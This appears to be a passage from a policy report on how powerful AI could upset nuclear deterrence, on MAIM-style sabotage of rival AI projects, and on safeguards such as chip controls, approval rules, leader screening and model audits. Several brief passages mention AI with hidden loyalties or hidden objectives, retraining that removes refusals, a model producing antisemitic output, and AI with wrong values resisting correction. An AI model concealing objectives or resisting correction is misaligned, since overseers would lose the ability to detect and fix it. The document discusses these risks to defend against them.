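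These doubts matter less if defenders have no time to respond. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. An AI that rapidly improved itself could give its owner a similar advantage much faster. The threatened country might not notice, Winter-Levy says, if the AI learned more from satellite images and intercepted signals that its owner already collected. But armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly, and they would have every reason to test it thoroughly before risking a nuclear war.

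Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed case for worry in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale thinks the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would let a country with a large lead build surveillance and missile defenses on a scale that nobody can afford today.

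The evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is weak. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examined, research took 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Rivals would have years of warning too, since nobody could hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

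Pimpale also expects more accurate weapons to make a disarming strike less deadly. With smaller warheads, it might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a toll he considers well within what countries accept when they start wars. If he is right, AI would reduce a leader's moral reluctance to strike as well as improve the strike's odds of success.

### What governments might do to protect their weapons

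Governments can act on this fear before anyone knows whether it is justified. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid that a drone could kill its president might let more people order a launch, or build its own version of Dead Hand. Either step would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

Nuclear powers broadly accept that a human should decide whether to launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not held sustained talks on how to put this into practice. The Irregular Warfare Center describes three powers bringing AI into their nuclear systems without agreeing on what counts as meaningful human control. It also cites analysts who observed that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats the competition entirely as a race to win and does not explain how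 its policies apply to nuclear command.

Even secure nuclear forces would not deter every first strike. Russia invaded Ukraine although the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities over Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose most of its influence elsewhere. Such a country would probably not use nuclear weapons in response to covert sabotage of its data centers, and a foreign arsenal offers no protection against a coup at home. The threat of retaliation is therefore a much better answer to Herd's fear of world conquest than to the more limited kinds of first strike.

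### Acting before the AI is finished

A country that doubted its ability to retaliate might decide to stop its rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that the threat of being stopped could itself keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

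Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state races to build superintelligence, other states have reason to stop it. It could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals can stop the project because large data centers are easy to spot and hard to protect. They might begin by spying, move on to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. A state that expected this would not try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they have recognized it.

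MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state following MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive first strike, although the aim would be to stop someone else from gaining domination.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect sabotage if any one of its rivals considers its project an unacceptable risk. This makes the threat harder to escape, but it also recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed rival decides whether to act. If each of four rivals had a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one would sabotage it would be 34%.

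### Can rivals see what they are trying to stop?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, is mainly about such mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. They might also miss a real advance, since better algorithms are far harder to see from outside than new data centers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

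Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side decides to attack first because it expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. Spying can worsen this fear, because secrets that reveal a rival's progress could also help the spying country catch up.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They expect self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react, and they want inspections to supplement spying. This is a reasonable defense of the policy, but they concede the danger when they write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable".

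Researchers also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Events in 2026 suggest the race can be fast without being open, since companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

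### Where is the red line?

Deterrence usually works better if people know what will provoke a response. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could agree on an earlier line once they had inspections, and that the line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

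The comparison offers little reassurance, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while AI research becomes autonomous gradually and mostly in private. Even Anthropic can only estimate how much of its own research Claude leads. A foreign government would find it hard to tell whether AI led 60% or 90% of a lab's research, and even harder to decide which level justified an attack.

### Is the prize too large?

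Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence can't stop the AI race because only the winner would gain supremacy, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. A state that expects certain defeat if it holds back will accept even a high risk of catastrophe. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out another problem with MAIM. A state that gives up its AI project ends up about as badly off as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try.

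The formula for a first strike also applies to a bid for dominance. If sabotage would merely waste money, the leader who values a shared world at 80 and winning at 100 might be left with 75 after a failed bid. The bid is then worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 20%. For the leader who values a shared world at 10 and would be left with 5, the threshold is about 5%. If a failed bid would bring nuclear war, the thresholds rise to the 90% and 55% calculated earlier. Mild sabotage is therefore a weak deterrent, and the threats that would deter properly could also start a terrible war.

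Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Small acts of sabotage would show the state that worse would follow. Having to spend heavily on protecting its project would slow it down, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would persist against such a response. They hope only to give governments some years to build a more reliable system.

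Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defense. Each side could sincerely believe it was defending itself, because a state that expects sabotage can also describe its race for superintelligence as self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave provocation, so a government that attacked a data center today would look like the aggressor to most of the world.

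### Why a cautious leader might strike

This reasoning doesn't require the leader to be a fanatic. Suppose a leader values the present shared world at 80, life under a rival's domination at 20 and nuclear war at −100. The leader doesn't want to conquer anyone, so a successful attack on the rival's AI would only preserve the shared world. If the leader trusted the rival, they would never attack, because they would gain nothing by it.

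If the same leader comes to see a 70% chance that the rival's AI will bring domination, waiting is worth only 38. An attack then looks worthwhile above a 77% chance of success if failure would mean nuclear war, or above 30% if failure would only leave the rival free to dominate. As their fear grew, cautious leaders would therefore turn to covert sabotage long before bombing, though the target might respond to sabotage with something worse.

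Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a government that fears it can may still attack. Mueller compares the desperation a country losing the AI race might feel to Japan's in 1941. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

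The first attack could come from a responsible government with inferior AI, acting against a holder of powerful AI who had no plans to attack anyone. Screening out unusual leaders would not prevent such an attack. This possibility undermines Herd's expectation that the least scrupulous holder of powerful AI would attack first.

Rivals might also show restraint. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies build AGI first and then make better use of it, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AI built by a private company. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while defeat in an AI race is much harder to picture and might not be so bad. Most leaders would hesitate to risk nuclear war to avoid a vaguer danger. Partly for this reason, Fearon thinks a planned disarming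 strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### What an unusual leader would add

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of "rational actors". Fearon notes that strategists have argued since the nuclear age began about how much to fear leaders who are crazy or unusually willing to take risks. Such leaders would affect deterrence partly by what they did and partly by what others expected them to do.

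A reckless reputation makes threats easier to believe. In Fearon's auction, a leader who seems ready to risk everything may win without fighting. President Nixon hoped to exploit this with what he reportedly called the madman theory. In October 1969 he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to frighten Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War, but the Soviet government did not help. An opponent may think the leader is bluffing, or may believe the threat and prepare for war.

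Any leader with a powerful AI would want to assure rivals that it was for peaceful purposes, but the same reputation makes such promises hard to believe. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, and that foreigners notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A leader who had called the rival nation evil for years would have little chance of persuading it. If the cautious leader in the example above rated domination by this person at −50 instead of 20, still saw the same 70% chance of being dominated, and failure meant nuclear war, the attack would look worthwhile above a 49% chance of success instead of 77%.

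A leader who didn't mind retaliation might also strike without expecting to destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Many academics think that destroying most of an arsenal isn't worth much, because the remaining weapons would still be devastating, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. An ordinary leader would probably find losing even two unbearable, but a ruler in a deep bunker, or one who expected God to reward the dead, might not.

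That would let a leader attack with much less capable AI than Aschenbrenner describes. In the example of 100 missiles, with a 99% chance of destroying each one, a leader willing to let up to two get through would have a 92% chance of an acceptable result, compared with 37% for a leader who needed to destroy them all. The records of Mao and Iran's rulers suggest that few leaders are so indifferent to losses, whatever they say in speeches.

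## What would lower the risk, and what does each measure assume?

The threat of retaliation restrains only leaders who fear it. Other measures would act earlier by limiting how many people hold powerful AI, requiring each holder to get consent, choosing holders more carefully, giving them less to gain from an attack, or building AI that refuses to carry one out.

### Fewer holders

Herd's argument assumes that nobody will stop powerful AI from spreading in time. Governments could try to stop it by controlling advanced computer chips, which, like uranium, are scarce and fairly easy to track. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues favor export controls, action against smuggling and chips that can verify their location. They would also keep large data centers out of autocracies, whose rulers could seize the machines or copy the AI stored on them. The United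 States already restricts chip exports to China. Amodei supports denying chips to authoritarian states, and wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that China was several years behind in making leading chips in large numbers.

Chip controls assume that powerful AI will keep needing huge amounts of computing. Anthropic expects the computing needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Controls may also push China to build up its own chip industry and make relations more hostile. They don't constrain people who already have the chips, such as American presidents and the heads of American companies.

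A rival without enough chips to train a model might steal a finished one. Althaus and colleagues cite a RAND analysis that found AI companies unprepared for the most capable attackers, such as foreign states. War would make theft harder to prevent. The Manhattan Project took strong precautions, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed comprehensive bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Better security is among the least controversial measures, but it can keep out inspectors as well as thieves, and the danger may come from the people who control access. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against a company's most senior executives.

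In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd describes a plan for the American and Chinese governments to control the most capable AI and stop everyone else from building it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that went along would share in the new wealth. The others would face AI-assisted surveillance, hacking and perhaps precise military force, and some of this enforcement would itself be a first strike. Herd thinks governments are usually more patient than companies, but he concedes that the plan could put power in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile.

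A moratorium is meant to prevent anyone from gaining control of powerful AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. He suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would accept a pause that included every relevant country.

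Such a pause would need inspectors who could catch cheats. In the earlier example, a hidden project with 1% of its rivals' computing power could catch up only if they stood still for two and a half years, and a moratorium would require them to stand still. Both superpowers would also need to take part, and neither wanted even a slowdown in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

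### One holder or many?

Reducing the number of holders lowers the chance that one of them will order an attack, but leaves fewer rivals to stop it. Suppose again that 2% of potential holders are prone to strike. A single holder has a 2% chance of being one of them, and with no strong rivals would almost certainly win. Among ten holders, the chance that at least one is prone to strike is 18%. If that leads to one attack, and the other holders can defeat 90% of attacks, the chance of a successful attack is about 1.8%, slightly lower than with a single holder. If they can defeat only half of attacks, it is about 9%.

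Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether defenders can stop an attacker. Herd doubts they can, and thinks government control may be "the best of a bad set of options" because he has heard of no other realistic way to limit dangerous AI. Even failed attacks could kill millions, which strengthens his case. But a contest to become the only holder of powerful AI would probably attract ruthless people, so the winner might be much more dangerous than a typical member of a group of ten.

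Forethought advises against merging AI projects unless other dangers make it necessary. It accepts that a single project would reduce racing and could protect its models better, but fears a coup from inside. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new competitors and leave a cartel of established firms. Anthropic's June proposal would partly avoid this by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. But if only the covered firms have leading models, exempting the rest does little to increase the number of holders of powerful AI who could restrain them.

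Spreading power is also risky if some of it goes to fanatics. Althaus and colleagues point out that if everyone who holds power has full control over their own territory, a fanatic can do anything to the people there. If they all vote on common decisions, fanatics will have a say in those decisions. Althaus and colleagues suggest a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering, but somebody would need enough power to enforce it against a leader with very capable AI.

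A joint project is a possible compromise. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) describes a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes for countries to pool computers, data and talent. Forethought would want any central project to answer to legislators, courts and ideally allied countries, and would want several organizations to sell access to its AI. It cites the wartime Quebec Agreement, which gave the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for countries sharing decisions. The agreement is also a warning, because a 1946 US law ended most of the cooperation.

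### More checks on each holder

A leader who needs other people's consent can't order an attack alone. Forethought suggests two ways to restore this restraint in an automated army. Many junior officers could each command a few AI weapons, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Or a large force could act as a single unit, but only on orders that several senior people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

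Requiring three officials to approve an attack assumes that they would decide independently and that there would be time to ask them. If 2% of officials would approve an unprovoked attack, the chance that three chosen at random would all approve is 8 in a million. But leaders appoint their officials, and a plotter would appoint accomplices. Officials who have all read the same alarming intelligence report may also all agree to attack. And a government that expects an attack within minutes will want to skip the approvals, so an emergency could put one person in sole command.

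Forethought also proposes that militaries buy AI from several suppliers that use different companies' models, so that one hidden loyalty could not spread through the whole army. A simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment would let people stop the weapons. But a plotter or foreign enemy who got hold of the switch could disable the army's defenses.

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties before the army bought an AI system. Forethought cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) asked teams to find a model's hidden objective. Teams that could examine its training data succeeded, while one that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need deep access. They also need to repeat their audits, because staff often retrain copies of a model during ordinary research, and any retraining could remove its refusals.

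Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the companies let evaluators in but have withheld some of what they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may also depend financially on the companies they check. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for such work, which gives Accenture a reason not to offend its client.

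Sharing the strongest AI with auditors, employees and legislators from all major parties would prevent one person from having sole access to it. It would also give more people the chance to misuse or leak it. To limit that risk, Forethought proposes different levels of access for different abilities. Most people could use the AI for planning and strategy, while people defending critical systems would get its hacking abilities first. Very few people could use it for weapons research, and several government bodies would supervise them.

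### Better holders

If most of the danger comes from a few people, choosing well who controls powerful AI could remove most of it. Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for very powerful positions for malevolent traits. They compare this to a top-secret security clearance, for which American investigators question former spouses, colleagues and neighbors. They also cite some evidence that personality affects decisions about war. Gallagher and Allen (2014) found that American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force.

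The difficulty is finding a test that a clever candidate can't fake. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Most existing tests are questionnaires or interviews, in which people can lie. Former colleagues may know what a candidate is really like, but a manipulative candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to develop them using people already diagnosed as psychopaths. Those people usually came to a doctor's attention through crimes or personal crises, so they may not resemble someone with enough self-control to rise to the top of a government.

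Suppose a test catches 90% of the 2% of candidates who are prone to strike first, and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. If five people who pass the test control powerful AI, the chance that at least one is dangerous falls from about 10% to 1%, although nearly three-quarters of the people who fail are harmless. If the test catches only half of the dangerous candidates because the others can fool it, the chance is still about 5%.

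Governments could abuse tests for malevolence by declaring their opponents psychopaths, and people who had done nothing wrong might reasonably object to losing a career over a brain scan. A sincere fanatic with no cruel tendencies would probably pass, as would a decent leader who was frightened enough to attack. Nobody could force a sitting dictator to take the test. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen by lot would at least be no more malevolent than the general population, which might be an improvement on a contest that favors the ruthless.

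### Less to gain by striking

Herd's proposed promise to share AI's civilian benefits would make waiting more attractive. The cautious leader in the previous section rated life under a rival's domination at 20 and saw a 70% chance of it. That leader would risk nuclear war if an attack had more than a 77% chance of success. If a credible promise of wealth and safety raised the rating to 60, the attack would need more than a 92% chance. The leader would still attempt sabotage with more than a 30% chance of success if failure carried no penalty. However, the leader would gain only a third as much from success as before, so a modest penalty might be enough to prevent the sabotage.

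Nobody could enforce the promise against a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Herd hopes wealth will grow so quickly that keeping the promise will cost very little. A more binding agreement would give the partners something in advance, such as a share in a joint project or data centers on their own soil, but this would also make them stronger if they later decided to attack.

Sharing would do least to restrain the leader who values a shared world at 10. That leader objects to people of the wrong faith ruling half of it, and more money would not change who ruled.

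### AI that answers to law or to its own values

If AI refused to carry out an attack, the character of the person controlling it would matter much less. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, refuse to help with coups and alert independent outsiders when someone asks for such help. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any rebellion, but whoever moved first would also have an advantage, because the weapons couldn't be used against them.

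An AI that refuses only illegal orders might still help a leader attack a foreign rival, which may be lawful, or build a secret loyalty into an AI, which may not be technically illegal. An AI with good values of its own could refuse those orders too, but somebody has to choose its values, and Althaus and colleagues warn that fanatics might base them on a holy book or *Mein Kampf*. Developers could instead tell the AI to serve what its holder would want after learning more and thinking longer. This might not help with a fanatic, who may wish to become more devout and unwavering rather than more open to evidence.

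Developers may also fail to give an AI the values they intended. In July 2025, Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). An AI with the wrong values might also resist correction.

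### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

The leading companies' commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, for example, let evaluators in and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he wants a federal law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law could restrain the head of a company, but it would do much less to restrain a president who controlled the agency enforcing it.

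On November 9, 2026, France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser.

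The companies promised to disclose known risks, allow independent evaluation, build ways to shut down their models and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations will focus on loss of control and on malicious uses such as hacking and biological weapons. It is unclear whether the evaluations would cover a president or chief executive giving orders to an AI that works as intended. A shutdown switch would not help if that person controlled it. The declaration is not binding, and the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

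Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign the proposed Manchester Compact at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems", but this doesn't specify which humans. The compact would also keep AI away from "bad actors", but G20 governments would probably disagree about who counts as a bad actor.

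*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analyzed 71 official documents and found that the G20 had kept cooperating on AI through a pandemic and a war. However, the AI principles it adopted in 2019 were not binding. Trump, whose country would matter most to a new agreement, wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Under that approach, the only protection against a leader who controls powerful AI would be that leader's own judgment.

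None of these commitments would bind a leader who meant to break them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It argues that they would still help, because removing them would have downsides for the leader, removing some would require other people's agreement, and opportunists might never get an easy chance. A determined fanatic, however, might spend years creating one. Forethought also thinks that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while none of them knows who will win. A leader who already has a commanding lead will have much less reason to agree.
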